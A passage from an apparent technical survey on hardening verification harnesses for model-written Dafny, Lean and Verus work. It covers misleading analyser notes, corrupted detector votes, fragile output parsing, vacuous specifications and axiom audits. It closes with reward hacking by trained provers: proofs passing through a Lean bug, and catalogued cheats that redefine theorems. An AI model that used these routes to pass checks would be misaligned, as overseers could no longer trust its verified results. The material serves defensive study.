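If A is positive, assurances shift verdicts towards their claim more than alarms do. A model that had only become more or less willing to flag code would have an A near zero. Liu and Gao devised the measure after seeing results from four configurations, then wrote down their hypothesis and ran seven new models. The mean A was +0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24, and A was positive for six of the seven. False assurances lowered detection by 13 to 19 points in four of these models. False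 alarms did not significantly lower the accuracy of any of the 11 configurations. No outside party time-stamped the hypothesis, so readers cannot verify that it was written before the seven new models were run.

The size of the effect varies by model and by set of functions. Kimi-k2.6 flagged most functions whatever the notes claimed. Qwen-plus seemed unaffected in the first set of functions, but false assurances lowered its result by 11 points in a later one.

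One possible explanation is that false assurances are harder to refute, because the model has to establish that a check is absent. To test this, Liu and Gao used a separate call to ask deepseek-chat to check each claim against the code. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so in the audits it had mostly failed to check the claims. Difficulty may still play some part, since among 57 pairs it refuted every false assurance for 36 functions and every false alarm for 48.

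Liu and Gao also tried changing how they presented the notes so that the models would check assurances. The table shows seven of their eight attempts with deepseek-chat.

| Change | Accuracy under false assurances | Later test on new functions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | +11 points, not significant | None |
| Reword each assurance as a claim to verify | +18 points | +8 points, not significant |
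| Remove all assurances | No effect, and the model found fewer vulnerabilities when the notes were true | None |
| Print the source line that each note cites | No effect | None |
| Have the model give a verdict before it sees the notes | +5 points | None |
| Check claims in a separate call and withhold the refuted ones | +6 points | None |
| Check claims in a separate call and list the refuted ones as contradicted by the code | +13 points | +12 points; for qwen-plus +6 points, not significant |

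Rewording the assurances produced a highly significant gain of 18 points on the 83 functions that Liu and Gao used to pick the best wording, but the gain largely disappeared on 66 new functions. Reporting a prompt's score on the same examples used to tune it can overstate the improvement in this way. Printing the source line did not help, even though the line contradicted the note.

The separate check has better support, but for only one of the two models. It also relies on a model to check a model's work, and it missed about a quarter of the false assurances in the earlier test. The study covers only short, isolated functions and uses an analyser that Liu and Gao built themselves. They suspect that a production tool's wrong guarantees would be harder to refute, in which case the real effect would be larger.

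### Agreement between tools

Adding more tools can help, depending on how the pipeline combines their reports. Zhang studied this in network security, using four detectors that examine each record of network traffic. Three label the record as harmless or as one of five types of attack, and the fourth, an anomaly detector, reports only whether it looks benign or anomalous. A language model reads the four reports and gives a verdict or abstains. Zhang replaced the output of one, two or three detectors with the same wrong label. For a real attack the label was "benign", and for harmless traffic it was a random attack type, which the anomaly detector could report only as "anomalous". In the main experiment, each wrong label carried a confidence value typical of that detector's correct answers, so the confidence value did not reveal the error.

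Zhang then added a *trust score*, computed from the raw traffic, which the corrupted detectors could not influence. For a record x and a label y:

T(x, y) = (distance from x to the nearest known example of any other label) / (distance from x to the nearest known example of y)

A score above 1 means that x resembles known examples of y more than anything else. If the detectors conflict, or the score does not match their vote, a fixed rule returns whichever of the two leading labels has the higher score, or abstains if that score is not above 1. In a parallel version, a language model receives the same score in plain language and makes the decision instead of the fixed rule.

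The table gives the accuracy when the same detectors stayed corrupted throughout. Abstentions count as errors.

| Who decides | None corrupted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the detectors | 100% | 71% | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without the trust score | 100% | 72% | 29% | 7% |
| Fixed rule, with the trust score | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with the trust score | 100% | 100% | 91% | 87% |

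Without the score, the model was about as accurate as a plain vote, though it often abstained where the vote would have been wrong. It seems to have been counting the tools that agreed. When the unaided models adopted a corrupted label, 95% of their explanations cited that number, and the corruption controls that number. In a verification pipeline, three tools built on Z3 may likewise agree only because they share a bug in Z3.

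With three detectors corrupted, the model given the score was more accurate than the rule, but the rule never adopted a corrupted label. The rule abstained in the 17% of cases it did not label correctly, and a fail-closed pipeline would record those as inconclusive. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, adopted the corrupted label in up to 8% of cases when given the same score. In an earlier version of the system, the models adopted the corrupted label 307 times. The score favoured the correct label in all of those cases, but 88% of the explanations cited it as support for the wrong one.

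Zhang's models had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may well read a score more reliably. The score also had an advantage in the test, since it identified every test record correctly by itself. When Zhang mislabelled 5% to 30% of the known examples, the rule's accuracy fell to about that of the faulty score, even with all four detectors working. The rule mostly abstained on the records where the score was wrong, while Qwen almost always followed the score. An independent check therefore becomes part of the trusted computing base, and operators have to measure its error rate too.

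### Handling Dafny's messages

Suppose the model submits `Largest` without the line `invariant m in s`. Dafny's output would look roughly like this, with some details left out:

```text
Largest.dfy(5): Error: a postcondition could not be proved on this return path
Largest.dfy(3): Related location: this is the postcondition that could not be proved
Dafny program verifier finished with 0 verified, 1 error
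```

A sound harness records that this attempt failed and sends the text to the model. Line 3 is `ensures m in s`, so the model can infer that the loop must preserve this fact, and it restores the missing invariant. The harness then compares the specification with the approved text and runs Dafny again. Only the new run counts towards the verdict. If the model had removed the error by deleting line 3, the comparison would have caught the change.

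If the harness decides by searching the output for the word "verified", it finds the word in the last line and records a pass for a program that Dafny failed to prove. Searching for "0 errors" is not much better, because "10 errors" contains the same characters. If the output quotes source lines, a comment in the candidate can supply whatever phrase the harness searches for.

Checker messages should serve only as repair hints. A misleading hint can waste an attempt, but it cannot produce a pass, because the next candidate must pass the same check. An instruction hidden in a message can do little more, as long as the model has no credentials and cannot write a verdict. The model's own account of a message should also serve only as a hint, because it may be wrong even when the checker's result is right.

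The harness should take the verdict from a structured result that the candidate cannot write. Dafny can save its results to a separate log, in formats such as CSV, with an outcome for each method. The harness would require a normal exit and exactly one successful entry for `Largest`, and would treat output it cannot parse as no result. Some fields in the log still contain names the model chose. The harness should compare those names exactly with the ones it expects and read the outcome only from the outcome field.

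The result also has to belong to the right run. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* that planted text could defeat a monitor that inferred where data came from by reading the recorded trace. Accepting only answers to lookups the agent had actually made fixed the weakness they tested without reducing detection. For Dafny, the harness can give each run its own identifier and output folder, and store a checksum of the file it submitted. These measures also keep out stale results.

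Even a genuine success message may cover less than its reader assumes. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash called a tool that checked only whether timestamps matched, and took its approval to also settle a question about locations. Dafny can correctly report success for a method with no `ensures` clause.

The pipeline should verify assurances before the model sees them, ideally with a program. If a static analyser reports that `n` is a valid index at the line `if s[n] > m`, the harness can insert `assert 0 <= n < |s|;` before that line in a scratch copy and run Dafny on it. If Dafny can't prove the assertion, the harness withholds the analyser's claim or marks it as unconfirmed. Where no program can check an assurance, the separate call that Liu and Gao tested is the best-supported option so far. Checking alarms is less urgent, because the models in that study usually checked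 them unprompted.

Finally, a program should make the decision. Kaynar and colleagues first had a language model veto an agent's answers if it classified them as made up. Of its 118 vetoes, 39 rejected correct answers and 46 rejected wrong ones. They then moved most of the final check into code, which tests whether the values in an answer appear in the tool output and recalculates totals. Together with a second model that monitored the agent's steps, this cut confident wrong answers from 17.3% of runs to 10.8%. The code cannot catch every error. If the tool output is truncated, a total added up correctly from the remaining rows will pass the check even though it leaves out the missing ones.

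When a requirement still needs a language-model judge, the judge should see the full tool record, not a summary. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) took runs that judges had assessed correctly and hid some of the steps, either by bundling them into one action or by delegating them to another agent. About 31% of the correct judgements then became wrong or unusable. Restoring the record recovered 85.5% of the lost judgements across all the ways of hiding evidence they tried.

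## Checking that the specification says what was asked

A harness can read Dafny's result correctly and still record a false pass, because Dafny checks the code against the specification, not the user's request. A *vacuous* specification is one that wrong programs also satisfy, because it requires little or nothing or because its assumptions cannot hold. An *unfaithful* specification may be precise but describes something other than what the user asked for.

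### Three wrong versions of `Largest` that verify

The first version has no postcondition.

```dafny
method Largest(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| > 0
{
  m := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts this program. It still checks matters such as types and termination, but it has nothing to prove about the result.

The second version keeps one of the two original postconditions, which is too weak alone.

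```dafny
method Largest(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures m in s
{
  m := s[0];
}
```

The first element is always in the list, so the proof succeeds, and the method returns 1 for the list 1, 3, 2.

The third version has both of the right postconditions. Its fault is an extra precondition with the comparison the wrong way round.

```dafny
method Largest(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
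  requires |s| > 0
  requires |s| < 1
  ensures m in s
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |s| ==> s[k] <= m
{
  m := 0;
}
```

No list has a length above 0 and below 1, so the precondition permits no inputs. Dafny has to prove the postconditions only for permitted inputs, so any method body would pass. A reviewer who read only the `ensures` lines would find nothing wrong. Dafny would report an error if other Dafny code called this method, but a Python program that calls the compiled version normally gets no such check and would receive 0 for every list.

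People wrote specifications with gaps long before language models did. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of IronFleet, a distributed system written and verified in Dafny. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did. The researchers in that study disabled the protection against duplicate requests with a small patch, and the faulty system still verified.

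### How much an accepted program has proved

Many evaluations of model-written Dafny report only the share of programs that Dafny accepts. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, divide that figure into three levels:

- Level 1: Dafny accepts the program.
- Level 2: the program also has at least one `ensures` clause.
- Level 3: at least one `ensures` clause uses a predicate or function from the specification.

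A predicate is a named condition that is either true or false, such as `IsLargest(s, m)`. Level 3 assumes that the pipeline keeps the specification in a separate file from the code, with its main conditions defined there under names. The test for Level 3 is called the *ensures-binding gate*. For a method with postconditions E₁ to Eₙ and a specification S, the gate accepts the method exactly when

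n ≥ 1 and, for some i, Ids(Eᵢ) ∩ Preds(S) ≠ ∅

Here Ids(Eᵢ) is the set of names that appear in the postcondition Eᵢ, and Preds(S) is the set of predicates and functions that S defines. One matching postcondition is enough. The gate inspects the program's syntax without calling the solver, so it takes less than 10 milliseconds per component.

Vempaty and colleagues applied the three levels to their reproduction of a 2025 pipeline by Li and colleagues, in which a model writes Dafny code and Dafny's compiler turns it into Python. They ran the reproduction with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of short programming exercises, ten times per exercise.

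| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Level 1, share of attempts | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Level 2, share of accepted programs | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Level 3, share of accepted programs | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The prompt is the most likely cause. Its example, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from Li and colleagues, shows a method without postconditions and a main program full of `expect` statements, and the model imitated this pattern. When Dafny verifies a program, it assumes that `expect` conditions hold, and it tests them only when the program runs. The model's code was still often right: 92.6% of the HumanEval programs passed the benchmark's basic tests. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the way evaluators summarise such a pipeline, not the pipeline itself. A user who saw the word "verified"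 would usually have had good code, but almost no proof about what it returned.

The gap between 99.1% and 1.9% is striking, but the 1.9% is easy to misread. Vempaty and colleagues stress that a missing reference does not prove that a specification is vacuous. The correct version of `Largest` fails the gate, because it writes its postconditions out in full and uses no named predicate. A useless specification can pass:

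```dafny
ghost predicate IsLargest(s: seq<int>, m: int) { true }

method Largest(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures IsLargest(s, m)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

The Level 2 figure is safer to use. On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition at all, so at most 5.3% had a useful one.

The second experiment used VCG, a pipeline that Vempaty and colleagues built. VCG runs the gate inside its repair loop, so every component it labels as verified has passed it. They used VCG to produce Rust programs for two benchmarks and ran hidden tests on the programs whose components were all verified. On MBPP-Rust, 124 of 1,080 such programs failed (11.48%), and on part of VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.82%).

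These failures could come from a specification that demands too little, or from a fault in the translation to Rust, in the code that connects the program to the tests, or in the tests. The study does not separate these causes, but it has some direct evidence about the specifications. Vempaty and colleagues ran VeriContest's full set of checks on the other 1,316 VeriContest programs, which had verified and passed their hidden tests. One check, Post2Exe, turns the postcondition into a program and runs it on right and wrong outputs, and another compares the precondition with a reference. Only 535 programs (40.7%) passed every check. Most of the others probably failed on the specification, since their code had already verified and passed its tests.

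All the main results come from one model, without confidence intervals, and one of the two pipelines is the researchers' own. They report that about 27% of VCG's verified components failed the gate in an internal audit before launch, but say this estimate still needs to be validated against the original records. These limitations cast little doubt on the Level 2 result, which requires only counting `ensures` clauses. It is less clear how common the problem is elsewhere, because that depends heavily on what the prompt requests.

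### Lean statements that do not match the problem

In a Lean benchmark, someone writes the formal statement beforehand and the model only has to prove it. The model cannot weaken the statement, but the statement may already be wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five widely used benchmarks (miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench) and their forks, a total of 13 versions with 10,318 problems, many of which appear in several versions.

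They wrote automatic checkers for common faults. Many of these faults involve operations that have a different value in Lean than in ordinary mathematics, or that have a value only in Lean. In Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, and dividing a real number by zero gives 0. When a statement contains a division, the checker tries to prove that the divisor is not zero and flags the division if it can't. Other checkers look for counterexamples and for assumptions that cannot all be true.

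The checkers produced 4,833 findings, but most are only warnings and the same fault in two forks counts twice, so the total is not an error rate. The findings with a machine-checked certificate are a stronger result. There are 398 of them according to the abstract and the sum of the counts for individual versions, but 399 according to the results text. ProverBench's use of axioms accounts for 199 findings, and this is a fault in what a proof may assume rather than in how a problem was translated.

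One example of a missing hypothesis comes from ProofNet. The textbook exercise concerns a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V, and asks for a subspace U that meets the null space of T only at zero and that T maps onto its whole range. The Lean statement leaves out "finite-dimensional", which makes it more general than the exercise, but it is still true. With the axiom of choice, which Lean's standard axioms include, every subspace has a complement, and any complement of the null space works as U. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore seem to be mistaken in describing the condition as essential to the result.

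One problem in an early version of CombiBench was to prove that 997 points in a plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints between them. The Lean statement did not require the points to be distinct. If all 997 coincide, there is only one midpoint, so the statement is false and no correct prover can prove it.

Contradictory hypotheses have the opposite effect. Another early CombiBench statement concerns an infinite word W that repeats with minimal period N. To express "minimal", its author wrote that no smaller number is a period:

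```lean
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N')
```

But 0 is smaller than N, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so in Lean 0 counts as a period of every word. No word satisfies the hypothesis, so a prover can derive anything from it in a few steps without solving the actual problem. Requiring N' to be positive removes the contradiction. CombiBench's maintainers have since corrected both statements.

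A statement can also become too easy by losing part of its conclusion. A 1983 olympiad problem in miniF2F asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where equality holds, but several versions of the Lean statement contain only the inequality.

These faults distort benchmark scores in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that they had shown to be unprovable. Two small provers had solved none of the originals, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the corrected versions and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. On ProofNet, pass rates fell after people repaired statements that were too weak. The two kinds of error partly cancel out, so a score can look about right despite them. In a verification pipeline, unprovable statements mainly waste effort, but statements that are too weak produce false passes.

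A surprisingly easy proof can be a sign that the formal statement doesn't match what was asked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount how the AI system Aristotle solved Problem 124 from a collection of Erdős's open problems. The formal statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. A harness could send unusually short proofs of supposedly hard statements to a person for review, although a long proof isn't evidence that the statement matches what was asked.

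Some faults are easier to prevent than to find. Lean can automatically treat an undeclared name as a new variable, so a model's typo may go unnoticed and change the theorem's meaning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning this feature off with `set_option autoImplicit false`, so that Lean reports an error.

### What each control catches and misses

No single control covers all of these faults. The main options differ in which faults they miss and which good specifications they wrongly flag.

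| Control | Catches | Misses | May wrongly flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement the model cannot edit | Weakening during the repair loop | Faults in the approved statement | Harmless rewording |
| Reference binding | Missing postconditions, and ones that ignore the agreed predicates | Predicates that demand too little, and contradictory assumptions | Complete postconditions without named predicates |
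| Good and bad outputs | Weak postconditions, and preconditions that exclude valid inputs | Faults that no chosen case exposes | Correct specifications, if a case is wrong |
| Strength check | Missing and weak postconditions | A precise description of the wrong behaviour | Requests with several right answers |
| Human review | A mismatch with the request | Subtle gaps in formulas | Correct but unfamiliar formulas |

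Locking the specification takes little work and has to come first, because a model that can still change it can undo every other control. The comparison with the approved text has to cover definitions too. If the body of `IsLargest` is changed to `true`, the `ensures` line looks the same but requires nothing. According to Lean's documentation, the comparator tool checks for this by confirming that every declaration used in the trusted theorem is the same in the solver's version. Silva and colleagues use a stricter rule in DafnyCert, where the validator empties the regions that a certificate's producer may fill in and requires the rest of the file to match the original byte for byte.

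#### Good and bad outputs

The next control is to run the postcondition on example outputs. For the list 1, 3, 2, the specification of `Largest` should accept 3 and reject everything else. A bad output that violates only one condition can reveal that the condition is missing. The output 1 violates only the upper-bound condition, and 4 violates only `m in s`. The output 0 violates both, so a specification missing either one would still reject it and pass the test. The contradictory version fails on the good output because its preconditions exclude the list.

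*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such checks work for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The study used four workflows and five models to write contracts (preconditions and postconditions) and proofs for 762 tasks. Verus accepted 7,081 of the 13,659 results that contained the required function. Good and bad cases exposed a problem in 23.6% of the accepted results. Of the 4,749 that passed every available case, Verus could prove that 63.2% had a contract equivalent to a reference contract.

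That 63.2% probably understates the quality of the contracts, because a failed proof of equivalence does not establish a difference, and a contract that guarantees more than the reference also counts as not equivalent. To guard against false passes, a contract only needs to be at least as demanding as the reference. Wang and colleagues could prove this for 78.7% of the contracts that passed every case, which leaves about a fifth without such a proof.

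They also made small changes to 395 contracts known to be equivalent to their references, producing 943 variants with known differences. The table shows how many variants the cases detected.

| Change | Variants | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition permits fewer inputs | 394 | 391 |
| Precondition permits more inputs | 62 | 46 |
| Postcondition demands less | 415 | 334 |
| Postcondition demands more | 72 | 0 |

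The row on weakened postconditions is the most relevant to false passes. About one in five weakened postconditions went undetected, and most of these were missed because no bad output violated only the missing condition. The zero in the last row is less worrying because Verus had proved that the code meets the stronger postcondition, so any good output produced by running equivalent code would meet it too.

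Completely vacuous contracts were rare in this study. In 1.4% of the accepted results, Verus proved that the postcondition was always true, and in about 0.1%, that the precondition was always false. The difference from the 94.7% on HumanEval is probably due to the task, since Wang and colleagues explicitly asked for contracts.

#### Strength checks

A strength check asks whether the specification allows more than one output for the same input. Silva and colleagues define this precisely for methods that always return the same output for the same input. Let A(x) be the set of outputs that the postcondition allows for input x:

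- The specification is *strong* if at least one input is permitted and A(x) has exactly one member for every permitted input.
- It is *weak* if A(x) has more than one member for some permitted input.
- It is *vacuous*, in a narrower sense than elsewhere, if no input is permitted.

For the list 1, 3, 2, the original specification of `Largest` allows only 3, while the version with only `m in s` allows any of the three numbers.

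DafnyCert, a tool that Silva and colleagues built, first tries to prove that a specification is strong. It generates a method that calls the original twice on equal inputs and asks Dafny to prove that the results are equal. A simplified version for `Largest` looks like this:

```dafny
method LargestTwice(s: seq<int>) returns (a: int, b: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures a == b
{
  a := Largest(s);
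  b := Largest(s);
}
```

Dafny verifies a call using only the called method's specification, not its body. With the original specification, `a` and `b` must be equal, as in the Debian file's uniqueness lemma. If the specification is only `m in s`, the proof that they are equal fails, even though the compiled method would return the same number both times.

The contradictory version would pass this test, since anything follows from its preconditions. DafnyCert therefore adds `assert false` at the end and runs Dafny again. If Dafny can prove the assertion, the assumptions contradict each other and the tool rejects the certificate. Otherwise, the preconditions are probably satisfiable, though the solver may have missed a contradiction.

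When DafnyCert cannot prove that a specification is strong, it tries to show that it is weak. It makes small changes to the code, called *mutations*, keeps the changed programs that still verify, and runs them until one gives a different output from the original. That program and the input prove that the specification is weak. For example, the specification for a method that counts the extra rungs a ladder needs required only `result >= 0`. DafnyCert replaced the method's body with `result := 0`, which still verified, and found an input for which the original returns 462.

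Replacing the body with default values is a crude mutation, but it exposed 68.7% of the 431 weak specifications in one sample while generating only 0.6% of the programs that the full set of mutations would need. For `Largest`, the body `m := 0` verifies against the version without postconditions and the contradictory version, but not against the one with `m in s`. A pipeline that can run only one strength check could use this one.

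Silva and colleagues certified 3,910 methods from two Dafny benchmarks, 91.3% of them automatically, which let them check the benchmarks' own labels. In VeriEquivBench's single-method files, which a language-model procedure had labelled, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were weak (70.2%). People had labelled the 218 methods from the other benchmark, Dafny-Synthesis, and 19 of the specifications they labelled strong were also weak.

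*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier version of the same idea. Its equivalence score takes an arbitrary output that satisfies the postcondition and asks Dafny to prove that the code returns exactly that output. The proof fails, for example, when a method returns the maximum of `a` and `b` but its postcondition is only `max >= a`. However, a failed proof does not show that the specification is weak. Silva and colleagues found that this encoding of the check loses information about arrays, and the proof succeeded for only 453 of their 587 strong specifications.

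A strong specification can still describe the wrong problem. If the user asks for the largest element of `s`, the postcondition `ensures m == s[0]` is strong and the body `m := s[0]` satisfies it, but the code returns the first element. Zeng and colleagues observed this kind of failure when models wrote both the code and the specification for new algorithm problems. GPT-5 had the highest rate of code and specifications that matched each other, at 2.65%, but many of those pairs solved a simplified problem. Newer models may well produce matching pairs more often, but a higher rate would not show that they solve the right problem.

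A weak specification can be the right one. If a user asks for the position of the largest element and the list contains it twice, both positions are correct. The harness should therefore turn a weakness certificate into a question for whoever approves the specification. A concrete question such as "Is 462 the only right answer, or is 0 acceptable too?" is much easier to answer than one about a formula.

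#### Human review

A specification can be precise and still describe the wrong thing. Only comparing it with the request can reveal this, and the user knows best what the request meant. But even experts miss gaps in formulas. Zeng and colleagues examined 50 expert-written programs from Dafny-Synthesis. An earlier review had found that 10% lacked the correct specification they were said to have, and Zeng and colleagues found faults or ambiguities in nine more. They could repair only eight of the 14 failures.

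Reference contracts can be wrong in the same way. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious references from their 762 tasks, and reviewers found probable defects in 36. Because the 61 were chosen for being suspicious, this is little evidence about the other 701. One of the 36, for a method that finds the smallest element of an array, did not require the result to be in the array, the same gap as a missing `m in s`. Verus had accepted 11 contracts for that task, from five models, and all of them included the condition. After Wang and colleagues added it to the reference, 10 of the 11 were provably equivalent to the reference. Agreement among several models against a reference is therefore a good reason to re-examine it, although the models can also make the same mistake.

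Zeng and colleagues propose translating the specification back into ordinary language so that the user can confirm it. This lets people who cannot read Dafny review the specification, but the translation can be wrong. In the paper's test of Grok 4 as the translator, another model judged 83% of the translations successful. A user could therefore approve an English sentence that differs from the specification. Showing the user some accepted and rejected outputs alongside the sentence would reduce that risk, because a program can compute those examples directly from the specification.

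Language models can also help reviewers decide which statements to read first. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems, checking each for six kinds of error. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its reports were correct. That is acceptable for setting the reading order but far too unreliable for an automatic verdict.

### Definitions left open for the solver

A Lean challenge that leaves a definition open, one of the weak points that LeanEval's maintainers admit, might look like this for the running example, with `sorry` marking the parts to fill in:

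```lean
def largest (s : List Int) : Int := sorry

theorem largest_bound (s : List Int) :
    ∀ x ∈ s, x ≤ largest s := sorry
```

A solver could define `largest` as the sum of the absolute values of the elements. That sum is never smaller than any element, so the theorem is true and the kernel will accept a proof of it. Comparator would accept the solution too, because it does not check the value of an open definition.

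Here the author can close the gap by adding a second theorem that `largest s` is in `s` whenever `s` is not empty. Together, the two theorems allow only one value for each non-empty list, as the two postconditions do in Dafny.

Adding theorems to a specification does not always help. In the Riemann hypothesis challenge, a solver can satisfy the theorem by returning the hypothesis itself. The theorem already determines the answer completely, because one of Lean's standard axioms makes equivalent statements equal, and so all valid solutions are equal. The challenge would therefore pass any strength check. But the author wants the answer written as either `True` or `False`, and a theorem about the answer's value cannot enforce this form, because `True` is equal to any longer true statement.

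The same problem arises whenever a question asks for a value. If the task is to calculate a sum, a solver can define the answer as that sum and prove the two equal without calculating anything. Specification writers who avoid leaving the definition to the solver may end up with a different question. A 1981 olympiad problem asks for the value of f(4, 1981), but the miniF2F version that Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined asks only for a proof of a formula relating f(4, y + 1) to f(4, y).

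Lean's documentation requires an additional reviewer, possibly a person, for every solution that fills in a definition. A small program is enough when the acceptable forms are easy to list, such as the word `True` or `False` or a number written in digits. When the solver has to construct a complicated mathematical object, a person has to judge whether the definition answers the question. Until then, a fail-closed harness records the result as inconclusive.

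## Checking that a proof assumes nothing it should prove

A checker can report success on a claim that nobody has proved, even when the specification is right and locked against edits and the kernel has no bugs. The kernel establishes only that a statement follows from what the author was allowed to assume, and it checks only what reaches it. The faults that allow this fall into five classes.

| Class | What happens | Control |
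|---|---|---|
| Assumed fact | The author marks a step as true without proving it | List everything the finished proof depends on, and reject placeholders |
| Added axiom | The candidate, or a file it imports, declares a convenient statement as an axiom | Accept only axioms on a fixed list |
| Trust in compiled code | A compiled program computes an answer, and the kernel accepts it without repeating the work | Keep the axioms that permit this off the list |
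| Changed statement | The theorem keeps its name but now means something easier | Compare the theorem, and every definition it uses, with a trusted copy |
| Interference | Code that runs during the build alters the checking environment | Build in a sandbox, then run the kernel again on the result |

Most verification languages have features of the first class. Dafny's verifier, for example, treats the condition in an `assume` statement as true from that point on. These features have legitimate uses, such as recording a trusted fact about hardware or an outside library, but they also let a model skip the part of `Largest` it can't prove.

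### Reading the list of axioms

In Lean, assumed facts and added axioms leave the same kind of trace. The placeholder `sorry` relies on an axiom named `sorryAx`, and the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on:

```lean
theorem same_largest (a b : Int) (h1 : a ≤ b) (h2 : b ≤ a) : a = b :=
  sorry

#print axioms same_largest
-- 'same_largest' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
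```

The list includes indirect dependencies. Let Dep(t) be the declarations that theorem t uses in its statement or proof, the declarations that those use, and so on. The command then reports

Ax(t) = { d ∈ Dep(t) : d is an axiom }

and the usual rule is to accept t only if

Ax(t) ⊆ { propext, Quot.sound, Classical.choice }

These are Lean's three standard axioms, and all of Mathlib, its main mathematics library, depends on them. If a proof uses a lemma from another file and that lemma contains `sorry`, `sorryAx` appears in the list even though the proof's own file looks complete. A rule that rejects only `sorryAx` would miss any axiom that a candidate declares under another name.

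Benchmark authors can accidentally let a proof assume the statement it should prove. When a problem file ends in `sorry`, Lean adds the unsolved statement to its environment, where other code can cite it as if it were proved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend instead the keyword `proof_wanted`, which declares a statement without letting other code use it.

### Trust in compiled code

Some proofs need a computation that is too slow for the kernel. The tactic `native_decide` compiles the computation, runs it outside the kernel and accepts the answer through an axiom named `Lean.ofReduceBool`. The trusted computing base then includes Lean's compiler. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, bugs in the generated code have led to proofs of `False`, from which any statement follows. `implemented_by`, which lets an author substitute different code for a definition when the program runs, has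 also led to such proofs. They advise evaluators to ban `native_decide` or restrict it carefully.

A proof that uses compiled code can still be honest and useful if its authors disclose that use. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026), a paper on finite fields, comes with a Lean proof that contains no `sorry`. Its main theorem depends on four axioms beyond the standard three. Two state results that the paper cites without formalising their proofs. The other two, `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`, appear because 25 small programs carry out large finite computations outside the kernel. The paper states that readers must trust the kernel, the named axioms, the compiler and interpreter for those 25 programs, and the formal statement with its four short definitions.

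A harness that permits only the standard axioms would reject this proof. An operator could extend the list of permitted axioms for this one theorem, but the pass would mean less and be harder to confirm independently, since outside checkers such as Lean4Lean do not support this way of running compiled code.

### What trained provers did

#### The `apply?` fault

Lean's `apply?` tactic searches the library for a lemma that fits the current goal. Before version 4.20.0, it could leave a hidden placeholder in a proof without logging an error. If the proof also triggered a certain second error, Lean dropped the theorem without sending it to the kernel or reporting a problem.

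Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this in at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs. One was for a miniF2F problem, and two were for PutnamBench, a set of problems from an American undergraduate competition. The two PutnamBench proofs came from the model's smaller, 7-billion-parameter version.

A later audit found many more cases. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) tested three provers on four benchmarks. They either sampled whole proofs or used a tree search that spends more attempts on promising proof plans. After a proof compiled, they added `#print axioms` to it and ran Lean again. Only DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had successful proofs that depended on `sorryAx`, and only on PutnamBench. The table shows its results on the 659 PutnamBench problems.

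| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Every proof that the audit removed had compiled and passed a scan for the word `sorry`. With whole proofs, going from 32 to 128 attempts seemed to solve five more problems, but after the audit the gain was one. Tree search produced more false passes in total, but at 128 attempts they made up about the same share of its successes (43%) as with whole proofs (44%), and Vamshi and Yang do not blame the search method. Each row comes from a single run.

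The counts come from one model and an old version of Lean, 4.15.0, so they don't measure how often current provers pass this way. The audit also has two gaps. It removed only proofs that depended on `sorryAx`, and it ran inside the same Lean environment as the candidate, where hostile code could interfere with the result.

In the examples from Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the theorem never enters Lean's environment, while Vamshi and Yang found theorems that were present but depended on `sorryAx`. A harness should therefore reject a candidate if Lean cannot find the theorem or if the theorem's axiom list contains anything unexpected.

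#### Nine patterns in LongCat-Flash-Prover

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter prover trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for proofs that passed the team's checks. Around training step 80, the pass rate on the training problems surged. The harness checked that each proof compiled and that the target theorem's definition was unchanged, but it let the model edit everything around the theorem.

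The team catalogued nine patterns of cheating in the model's output. Five change what the theorem means:

- replacing the theorem with a trivial one of the same name
- adding a global variable that acts as an extra hypothesis
- redefining a concept that the statement uses
- substituting a local version of a standard operation, such as divisibility
- altering a definition that came with the problem

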